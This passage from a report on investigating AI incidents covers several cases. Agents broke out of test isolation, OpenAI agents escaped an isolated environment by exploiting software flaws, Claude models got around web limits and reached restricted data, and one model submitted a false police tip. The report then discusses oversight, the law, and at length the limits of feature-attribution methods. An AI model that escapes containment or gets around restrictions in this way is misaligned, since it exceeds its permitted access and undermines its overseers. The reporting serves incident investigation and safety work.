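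xAI's experience is a reason to ask for such figures. After Grok's "white genocide" posts in May 2025, xAI promised a monitoring team that would work around the clock. In July it still took xAI some 16 hours to switch Grok off after the faulty update.

Cutting off internet access is a simpler fix, and it would have been enough to prevent Anthropic's four break-ins. The company moved its riskiest internal hacking tests into stronger isolation and searched the transcripts of recent evaluations. It found no model breaking through to outside resources where its own isolation tools were in use. It did find misconfigurations that models had exploited, but none had led to a compromise of an outside system. Anthropic notes that AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its hacking tests. But removing direct internet access did not contain OpenAI's agents, which escaped from such an environment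 by exploiting previously unknown flaws in a service for installing software.

Anthropic now asks outside testers who use pre-release models with reduced safeguards to have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins, and to confirm that the task has a solution. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts ("You do not have internet access"), because a false statement of fact may lead the model to treat real systems as simulated.

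Anthropic's replays only partly support the advice on instructions, because a reminder of the permitted scope lost much of its effect within three turns. An instruction in the opening prompt may be more than a thousand actions old by the time it matters. Giving the model a permitted way to stop has better support, because it worked in every replay with the internal research model.

These repairs also delayed training. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold.

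### The cases Anthropic found later

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reported further cases. Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. They also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on their own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified the agencies. It describes the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

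IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in a form on a police website that it might have information about a homicide and recalled seeing someone who matched the description. The model left the name and contact fields empty. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) reported that the tip went to the Philadelphia police in July and was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

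Anthropic's earlier search had found nothing else as severe as the four break-ins. The October cases are consistent with that finding, but they show how much can fall below that level of severity. They also show the limits of tests based on past incidents. A test about hacking would not reveal that a small model might invent a witness statement while filling in a web form.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. This should prevent repeats in those evaluations, but it does not cover staff's own use of Claude, where some of the behaviour also occurred. It also makes it harder to learn how a model behaves on the live web before customers use it there. Anthropic did not name the affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses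 in their systems. Those are fair reasons, but without the names outsiders cannot check whether the impact was minimal.

### Outside investigators

METR proposed a fuller outside check on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The proposal, which The Decoder summarised, sets out what an investigation should answer and what access it would need. In May, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents at several companies acted against their users' intentions.

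Investigators would establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active and how the agents' reasoning changed during the incident. They would ask whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in training and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address it. They would need to run the models, see complete transcripts or test environments, interview staff and search the training data with automated classifiers. Ideally, someone would also retrain a model with parts of the data removed. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner.

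OpenAI's arrangement with METR and Redwood Research fell well short of this, because it gave them no access to the main model, its training or the planned repairs. OpenAI writes that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its understanding of the incident. Its Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversaw the repairs. Both bodies may well be rigorous, but they belong to the organisation whose repairs they are judging.

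Anthropic announced on 9 September that METR would investigate all four break-ins, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees allowed to share confidential information. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs. Eight weeks from the announcement was 4 November, and METR's list of publications, which runs to 5 November, includes no report on the incidents.

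How much such a report can disclose will depend on its terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review but made no redactions. It did redact much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the material could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material.

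Incident investigators could face the same difficulty. To show how training produced a behaviour, they have to describe the training, which is what a company is most likely to regard as a trade secret.

Ezell and colleagues list logs and documentation that they want developers to give investigators on request, but this access is of little use if developers don't keep the records long enough. Anthropic's fourth break-in happened in January and came to light in August, so logs that expired after 30 days would have been gone for about six months.

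The incident at OpenAI suggests that investigators also need a usable copy of the model and logs that the agents cannot alter. METR took up the second point in October, arguing that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as posing systemic risk, to track, document and report serious incidents. Providers must send these reports, with possible corrective measures, to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Serious incidents include those that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

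A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines for this. A developer that learns its model was involved in an incident must send a first report within two days if the incident seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. Developers should also provide a root-cause analysis that covers the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, such as the inputs and any safeguards that failed. They must keep incident documentation for at least five years.

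California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires much less explanation. Developers of frontier models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must state the date of the incident, describe it plainly, and say why it qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The law does not require a root-cause analysis. New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

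These laws may not cover the incidents of July 2026. California's definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The EU's duties apply to models on the European market, and the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was for internal research only.

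The reporting deadlines would not have been hard to meet. OpenAI disclosed its involvement one day after connecting its agents with the attack, and AISI disclosed its incident within a week. Explanations took far longer. OpenAI published its technical report 37 days after making the connection, and AISI published its study of the model's behaviour 87 days after discovering the incident. The Code's staged reports fit this pattern better than a single early deadline would. A law that required a root cause within days would probably produce more explanations like the one Anthropic had to withdraw.

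## What theory says attribution scores can and cannot mean

The EU's Code of Practice calls on developers to explain an incident partly by its inputs. Feature attribution methods, which seem well suited to this, score inputs by their influence on an output. Different methods can define influence differently, so their scores for the same output can differ even if each is correct by its own definition.

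Suppose a mail filter rates messages for fraud by two warning signs, a suspicious link (x₁) and an unfamiliar sender (x₂). Each sign runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present). The filter adds them up, but its rating never goes above 1:

f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

A harmless message has both signs, so its input is (1, 1). It gets a rating of 1, and the filter wrongly blocks it. Either sign alone would have been enough to block it. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a tiny network that computes the same function to show where some common methods fail.

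### Five ways to score an input

The plain gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each feature, measured at the actual input:

scoreᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

At (1, 1), the two signs add up to 2, well above the cap, so a tiny change in either makes no difference and both scores are 0.

Leave-one-out removal sets one feature to its baseline value, x′ᵢ, and measures how far the output falls:

scoreᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ)

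Without the link, the filter still returns f(0, 1) = 1. It also returns 1 without the unfamiliar sender, so both scores are again 0.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients, which accumulates the slope along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The line starts at a baseline of (0, 0), a message with neither sign, and passes through the points (α, α). The output rises until α reaches 0.5, then stays flat. Each feature's slope is therefore 1 for half of the line and 0 for the rest, so each feature gets a score of 0.5.

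The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. It adds the features to the baseline one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes:

scoreᵢ = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of features, S is any group of features that excludes i, and s is its size. v(S) is the output when the features in S have their actual values and the others have their baseline values. Whichever of the link and the sender comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.5 over the two orders. SHAP is a popular set of tools for estimating Shapley values.

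LIME makes altered copies of the input with some features removed, runs the model on them, and fits a linear function to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The slopes of that function are the scores. For the filter, the two signs can be present or absent in only four combinations. If all four have equal weight, each slope is 0.5. If the combination with neither sign has almost no weight, both slopes approach 0, because the filter returns 1 for the other three.

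### Different scores for different questions

| Question about the blocked message | Method | Link | Sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would a slightly weaker sign have changed the rating? | Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Would removing this sign alone have changed it? | Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 |
| How much of the rise from an empty message came from each sign, if both grew together? | Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
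| How much does each sign add, averaged over the orders in which they could arrive? | Shapley value from (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| What raised the rating above that of a message with the link and a familiar sender? | Integrated gradients from (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Every row is correct. In the last row, the link scores 0 automatically because it has the same value in the baseline as in the message. The sender scores 0 because the link had already raised the rating to its cap.

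Integrated gradients and Shapley values are complete, meaning their scores add up to the difference between the output and the output at the baseline, f(x) − f(x′). The investigator determines this difference by choosing the baseline, and it is 1 for (0, 0) but 0 for (1, 0). The gradient and leave-one-out scores are not complete, because they sum to 0 even though the rating is 1 higher than for an empty message.

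Complete methods can disagree when the baseline is intermediate. With a baseline of (0.5, 0), a message with a mildly suspicious link and a familiar sender, integrated gradients gives the link 1/6 and the sender 1/3, while the Shapley value gives each 1/4. Both pairs add up to 0.5, as completeness requires. Sundararajan and colleagues give a similar example, min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley value splits it equally. They call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result.

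Researchers have tried to settle such choices with axioms, which are properties that any good method should have. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proves that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies certain lists of axioms, after others had found counterexamples to earlier claims of uniqueness. This is a good reason to use the method if an investigator needs those properties, but it does not help them choose a baseline.

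Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the model's output is close to zero, such as a black image for object recognition. But integrated gradients calculates each pixel's score by multiplying by its difference from the baseline, so with a black baseline every black pixel scores exactly 0, even if the model recognised a black cat by its fur. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a baseline by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For a chatbot that misbehaved after someone edited its instructions, the natural baseline is probably the previous version of those instructions. An empty prompt would mix the effect of the edit with the effect of having any instructions at all.

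Investigators also have to decide what it means for a feature to be absent. Suppose the two warning signs always occur together, in half of all messages, and a second filter uses only the link. One version of the Shapley value fills in a missing feature with values drawn at random from other messages, and gives the link 0.5 and the sender 0. Another version uses the filter's average output over messages that share the known features. An unfamiliar sender implies a suspicious link, so this version gives each sign 0.25, even though the filter doesn't use the sender. An investigator who wants to know what the filter used needs the first version.

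The same distinction applies to the complaint in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and gradients can all give weight to a "suppressor", a variable that has no statistical link to what the model predicts but helps the model cancel noise. For example, a model that estimates fever from a thermometer in a hot room might subtract the room's temperature. Giving weight to room temperature is misleading if a doctor takes the scores as a list of symptoms, but right if the doctor wants to know why the model got a patient wrong, since the model did use it.

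Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions. They want researchers to report whichever of five choices apply to their method: how it represents an absent feature, the reference input, the path from the reference input to the actual input, the altered inputs it samples, and the rule it uses to pass scores back through a network. A post-incident review that publishes a heat map could reasonably report the same choices.

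### When either cause would have been enough

Removing only one of the two warning signs would not have stopped the filter from blocking the message, so neither sign is a root cause by itself, and only the pair is. An investigator who tests one feature at a time would wrongly rule out both.

This could easily happen with prompts. xAI blamed three lines in Grok's prompt for its antisemitic posts. If each line alone was enough to cause them, removing the lines one at a time would have had no effect, wrongly suggesting that none of the three was responsible. Adding each line by itself to the old prompt would have shown that each could cause the posts.

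Scores of 0.5 each avoid the mistake of clearing both signs, but they don't reveal that either was enough. Three quite different filters all get the same scores from a baseline of (0, 0):

| Filter | Formula | Integrated gradients and Shapley scores | Drop if one sign goes | Drop if both go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either sign is enough | min(1, x₁ + x₂) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Each sign adds half | (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
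| Both signs are necessary | max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

If a filter makes the error only when both signs are present, fixing how it handles either one prevents the error, but if either sign is enough to cause the error, the engineer has to fix both.

*InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) explains why the Shapley value is the same in such cases. The Shapley value divides the part of the output that depends on a combination of features equally among those features. In the filter where either sign is enough, each sign contributes 1 alone and the combination contributes −1, because the output is still 1 when both are present. Each sign gets half of the −1, so its score is 0.5. Where both signs are necessary, each contributes 0 alone and the combination contributes 1, so each sign again scores 0.5.

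Agreement between methods is little protection against this, since integrated gradients and the Shapley value agree on all three filters. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to produce similar scores, so agreement between two such methods is not independent confirmation.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that the problem is general. Its theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linearity here means roughly that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

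The theorem also assumes that the model could be any member of a moderately rich class, which must include models whose output can rise and fall freely between the baseline and the input. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The theorem applies to questions about the model's behaviour near the input, such as whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the output.

With a single feature, the proof compares two models that give the same output at the baseline x′ and the same output at the input x. Near x, one model's output is rising and the other's is falling. A complete method must give the feature the same score in both models, f(x) − f(x′), so the score can't show whether the output is rising or falling there. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because one can build a model as a sum and apply the same construction to each part.

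So for such questions, no rule for reading the scores can be guaranteed to beat random guessing. If a rule detects a property at least 90% of the time in every model that has it, it will also falsely detect the property about 90% of the time or more in some models that lack it. This result applies to practical tasks such as checking whether a model relies on a spurious feature or telling a rejected applicant what to change.

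The theorem concerns the worst case, so the scores may still be useful for a typical model. Only experiments can establish how often they mislead in practice. The theorem also does not cover the plain gradient, which is not complete. For small enough changes to the input, the gradient correctly shows whether the output rises or falls, because that is what it measures.

Enouen and Liu object that such tests are badly posed for SHAP. In their view, a SHAP score measures height (how far a feature has raised the output), and it is a mistake to read it as a slope (how the output would change if the feature changed). They are right about what the score means, but people who look at a heat map often want to know the slope, so the practical problem largely remains.

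Enouen and Liu also prove that SHAP passes every test of this kind only if the models have no interactions between features. As a practical check, they suggest training a simple model that adds up a separate function of each feature. SHAP is generally trustworthy on that data if the simple model matches the original model's accuracy, but users should be wary if it falls well short, as it did when they tried to classify birds in photographs. Language models would probably fail this check on most tasks that matter in an incident, since the meaning of an instruction depends heavily on the words around it.

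### Running the model again

Bilodeau and colleagues also show that once someone has defined the question, simply running the model many times on suitable inputs can outperform many complicated attribution methods. This constructive result is more useful to an investigator than the paper's negative results.

Running the mail filter on all four combinations of the two signs shows whether either sign was enough on its own, which no pair of attribution scores can show. Larger problems require sampling. If the output changes for at least 1% of similar messages, an investigator who tests 300 of them at random has about a 95% chance of seeing it change. Anthropic took this approach when it replayed edited transcripts.

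Testing every combination of prompt parts would take too many tests. With 20 parts, there are 20 ways to remove one, 190 ways to remove two and 1,140 ways to remove three, but over a million combinations altogether. Testing all the pairs is practical and would find two causes that could each have produced the failure. For larger combinations, an investigator needs some idea of where to look. Attribution scores may help by suggesting candidates, as long as the investigator then tests them.

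### Shapley values and irrelevant features

The computer scientists Huang and Marques-Silva raise a more specific objection to Shapley values in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They consider sets of features whose values fix the prediction, whatever values the other features take. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one such set from which no feature can be dropped without losing this guarantee. One would expect irrelevant features to score 0, or at least less than relevant ones.

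A Shapley value can be zero for the feature that determines a model's output and positive for an irrelevant one. Suppose a lender's model gives every self-employed applicant a risk grade of 3. Employed applicants get 0 if they have never missed a payment and 4 if they have, and all four kinds of applicant are equally common. For a self-employed applicant who has missed a payment, self-employment alone determines the grade, so the missed payment is irrelevant. If the Shapley calculation averages the model's grade over the possible values of the features it leaves out, self-employment gets a value of 0 and the missed payment gets 0.5.

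Without any information, the expected grade is 2.5. Learning first that the applicant is self-employed raises it to 3, but learning this after the missed payment lowers it from 3.5 to 3, so the two effects cancel out. The score correctly averages these changes in the expected grade, but it is a poor guide to what determined the grade.

In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), the two researchers describe a decision tree in which an irrelevant feature has the largest Shapley value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), they answer the criticism that their examples are artificial by pointing to the vast number they have found. But that number does not show how common such cases are among the models people use,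 and the paper with the proof leaves the distribution of such functions to future research.

Enouen and Liu warn that a score of zero at one input does not necessarily mean the model ignores the feature. The function cos(2πx₁) + sin(2πx₂) depends on x₁, but at x₁ = ¼ the score for x₁ is 0 because the cosine equals its average there. A user who wants to know whether a model uses a feature at all should look at the feature's scores over many inputs.

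In *The Explanation Game*, the critics Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) have since proposed a new definition of SHAP scores that they say removes the flaws. They argue that explainability research need not abandon the Shapley value. Its formula for sharing credit can stay if the quantity being shared changes. For instance, a group of features could get a value of 1 if it is enough to determine the output and 0 if it is not. In the lender's case, self-employment would then score 1 and the missed payment 0.

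### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a newer impossibility result: when features carry much the same information, no ranking of them can be complete, faithful to the model and stable across retraining. In a credit model, for example, income and the ratio of debt to income may overlap in this way. Retraining with a different random seed can produce a model that is just as accurate but relies mainly on the other feature. A ranking that stays the same must then misdescribe one of the two models, unless it treats the features as tied and so is no longer a full ranking. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step.

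One recommendation is to average attribution scores over at least 25 trained models and report ties. This makes sense for a bank that wants to know which features matter in its data. It would not help much with a post-incident review, which has to explain the one model that failed, because an average over 25 others could hide what was peculiar to that model. Retraining a large language model 25 times would also be far too expensive. The result is still a reason not to assume that the next version of a model will rely on the same inputs.

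### Several circuits for one behaviour

Looking inside the network does not remove the ambiguity. Some researchers try to explain a behaviour by finding a circuit, a small part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then working out what algorithm it runs. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examined whether this approach leads to a single answer.

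They trained networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They first searched for circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour without error, then for consistent ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. They found many such circuits, and several valid readings of each.

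They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from a candidate algorithm and looking for it in the network. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and compared the outputs. Two different algorithms passed this test perfectly, each in more than one part of the network.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that interpretations must differ because they depend on the level of detail. That is true, and the differences would be harmless if one explanation only summarised another. But the explanations in Méloux and colleagues' work conflict, because the researchers had fixed both the behaviour and the way of simplifying it.

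Later work suggests that the problem extends beyond toy networks. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same task, because a large network contains so many possible circuits that some will produce nearly identical results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports signs of the same ambiguity in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, which is still small by current standards.

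*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative explanations were common when a model had low confidence in its answer and less common when it had high confidence. Circuits may therefore be especially hard to identify in incidents where the model was close to choosing a different action. This may apply to several of the harmful actions that Anthropic replayed, since they occurred in only some of the runs.

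Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. A developer who only wants to predict or change a behaviour can use any circuit that works, but uniqueness matters if the developer submits the circuit to a regulator as the reason for a failure. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible analysis choices and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. A company could therefore submit one explanation in good faith when an equally careful analyst would have submitted another.

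*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) traces part of the difficulty to networks in which any of several pathways could produce the behaviour alone, just as either warning sign could block the message. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help when two are equally simple. More varied interventions can help, such as disabling both pathways together or switching on one at a time. If the evidence still fits several explanations, the paper recommends reporting all of them. For the blocked message, a reviewer would write that either the link or the sender alone would have been enough to block it.

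## Experiments on the stability and faithfulness of feature attribution

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that attribution scores can mislead, but a worst-case proof does not show how often this happens. Researchers have studied that question in experiments since about 2017. The early experiments, on image classifiers that are tiny by today's standards, are now mainly of historical interest, though several of the faults they revealed have since appeared in language models.

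Experimenters usually can't check an explanation against the correct answer, because nobody knows which inputs a large network really used. Most instead test for properties that a good explanation should have. For example, its attribution scores should stay stable under irrelevant changes, and they should change when someone severely damages the network.

### Changing the input but not the prediction

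In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) used 512 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. A small network classified all 512 correctly. Ghorbani and colleagues scored every pixel with plain gradients, integrated gradients and Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT, then added random noise too faint for a person to see. The network's labels stayed the same, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels were still in the top 1,000.

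That figure somewhat exaggerates the problem, because random noise barely changed the maps' overall shape. Noise designed to shift a map changed it far more. In one case the network still labelled a picture as a trailer truck, but the highest scores moved from the truck to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate.

Ghorbani and colleagues blame the network, rather than the attribution methods, when heat maps differ between nearly identical inputs. A gradient measures how the network responds to tiny changes at one input, so it should differ at a neighbouring input if the network responds differently there. Jacovi and Goldberg would count this instability against the method. Either way, investigators have a problem, because a heat map for one input may not hold for a near copy of it.

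Methods that don't use gradients can be just as unstable. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) describes a test on a network that reads handwritten digits. Slight noise barely changed the predicted probabilities but considerably changed the explanations, most of all those from LIME.

LIME has a second source of instability because it picks its altered copies of the input at random, so two runs on the same input can give different scores. This is sampling error, and making four times as many copies should roughly halve it. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, increased the number of copies until the scores settled, and ended up using 3,000 copies per case for tables of personal data and 500 for news text. Rerunning LIME with a few different random seeds is an easy check, but it catches only this error, since a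 method can return the same wrong scores every time.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a small network on images of digits whose pixels ran from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then made a copy of the network that took the same images stored as −1 to 0, and adjusted the constants in its first layer so that both networks always gave the same output. Plain gradients produced identical maps for the two networks, but integrated gradients with a baseline of all zeros produced different ones.

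This result is less damning than it seems, because the two maps measured influence against different images. A baseline of zero is black for the first network and white for the second. With a black baseline for both networks, the maps matched. But Kindermans and colleagues could make that baseline fail too, by adding a checkerboard to every image and adjusting the second network to cancel it. The checkerboard then appeared in the heat map, although it had no effect on any prediction. A reviewer who reuses an attribution tool after the developer has changed how inputs are prepared should check what the old baseline now represents.

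### Scrambling the network

An edge detector is a simple filter that outlines the objects in a picture. Its output can look very similar to a good heat map, even though it never uses the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) examined whether some attribution methods were doing little more than detecting edges.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output back, and compared the heat maps before and after. A second test trained a network to memorise shuffled labels, so that a picture of a shoe might be labelled "shirt", and compared its heat maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. An explanation that depends on what the network has learned should look quite different after either change.

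Plain gradients passed the test, as did GradCAM, which scores regions of the picture using one of the network's last layers. Guided Backprop modifies the gradient by discarding negative values on the way back through the network, which makes cleaner pictures. It failed because its maps stayed almost the same however much of the network the researchers destroyed.

The integrated gradients map of a photograph still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had scrambled many of the network's layers. But the signs of the scores, which show whether each pixel counts for or against the label, had changed almost at once. Someone who looked only at the outline could easily have mistaken the scrambled network's map for a real explanation. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports the same leftover outline for relevance propagation, which divides the output score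 among the inputs by working backward layer by layer. A modified version of the method removed much of the outline.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a good method can fail the test. An ordinary picture of a digit contains nothing except the digit, so a trained network and a random one might both respond mainly to it, and a good method would then give similar maps for both. Yona and Greenfeld deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from half ones. On this task, Guided Backprop, which had failed before, passed because its maps for the trained and random networks were clearly different.

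*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that pure noise gets an excellent score on the randomization test, because one random map never resembles another. Gradient maps are noisy, which may partly explain their high scores. Many networks also have connections that skip over a layer, so information still gets through after that layer is scrambled, and a faithful explanation should stay partly the same.

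Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can rule out a method but should not be used to rank the methods that pass. Researchers still use it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to an image model designed to be interpretable, and the maps changed greatly when the weights did. This is evidence against one serious fault, that the maps don't depend on the model's weights, but random noise would also have passed the test.

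### Removing what scores highest

A more direct test of faithfulness is to remove the inputs with the highest scores and see whether the prediction changes. But a photograph with many pixels greyed out is unlike any image in the training data. If the network then fails, the missing pixels may have held information it needed, or the image may just be too different from those it was trained on.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a network loses on pictures with deleted pixels because such pictures are unlike its training data. Their network classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, but only 0.5% when they blanked out 90% of the pixels at random. A new network trained on pictures with the same kind of holes reached 63.53%. So roughly five-sixths of the original drop came from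 the unfamiliar holes and not from missing information.

"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" (Hooker et al., 2019) proposed retraining networks after removing pixels, because a network can lose accuracy simply from seeing altered pictures it was not trained on. For each attribution method, the researchers removed the highest-scoring pixels from all the training and test pictures, trained new networks from scratch, and measured how far accuracy fell. They took a larger fall as evidence of a better method. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than removing pixels at random, and often did worse. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Both add noise to the picture many times and combine the resulting maps. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared scores, and VarGrad takes their variance.

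Retraining creates another problem, because the network being tested is no longer the one that produced the scores. If two parts of a picture carry the same information and the original network used only the first, the new network can learn to use the second when the first is removed. Accuracy then stays high, and a correct explanation looks wrong. The test is therefore more useful for finding where the useful information lies in the data than for finding what a particular model did with it, which is what a post-incident review has to establish. Retraining a large language model for every method would also cost far too much.

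The two winners may owe part of their success to the shape of what they removed. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred the heat maps. Blurring cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Removing pixels according to a blurred map takes out solid patches, which are harder to work around than scattered dots. With half of each bird photograph removed at random, the retrained network still classified 71% correctly when the missing half was single pixels, but only 28% when it was one rectangle. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two best methods tended to remove whole objects. Their random control used scattered pixels, and random rectangles would have been much harder to beat.

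To make the removal gentler, Binder and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring patches with blurred copies, which keep the colours but lose the detail. By this measure, relevance propagation and Guided Backprop clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Several of the researchers had helped to invent relevance propagation, so they had a stake in the outcome. The team also accepts that covering the patches differently could give different results.

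Put side by side, the older tests hardly agree on anything:

| Method | Shift in how images are stored | Scrambled weights | Removal with retraining | Removal by blurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map unchanged, as it should be | Passes | No better than random | Weaker |
| Guided Backprop | Map unchanged, as it should be | Fails | No better than random | Stronger |
| Integrated gradients | Depends on the baseline | Outline stays, signs change | No better than random | Weaker |
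| Relevance propagation | Map changes in its basic form | Outline stays | Not among the methods tested | Stronger |

Some evaluations are even easier to pass. Sarpong and Commey note that researchers sometimes grade a method by whether its scores add up to the change in the output. Integrated gradients and Shapley values meet this criterion by construction, so a good grade gives no new information about them.

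### Tests with a known answer

Experimenters can avoid most of these problems by building a case in which they know the cause. Hooker and colleagues did this to check their own test. They generated data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried any information, and ranked the useless inputs first, the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the top-ranked inputs, so the worst ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until they had removed all 12 useless inputs. The experiment is good evidence against deleting inputs without retraining, but it used a simple linear model and did not test any attribution method.

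Yona and Greenfeld tested attribution methods on a planted cause. They placed two small photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name whichever one showed something from a fixed list of five things. To do well, the network had to ignore the other photograph. In the examples they show, both plain gradients and Guided Backprop highlight the espresso but not the baboon.

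This is encouraging but rather weak evidence. The researchers published example pictures but no success rate, and Adebayo and colleagues had warned against judging maps by eye. The network's accuracy was about 77%, so the network itself did not always find the relevant object. The task was also easy because the cause filled half of the picture, whereas the cause of a real incident may be a few words in a very long transcript.

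### When methods disagree

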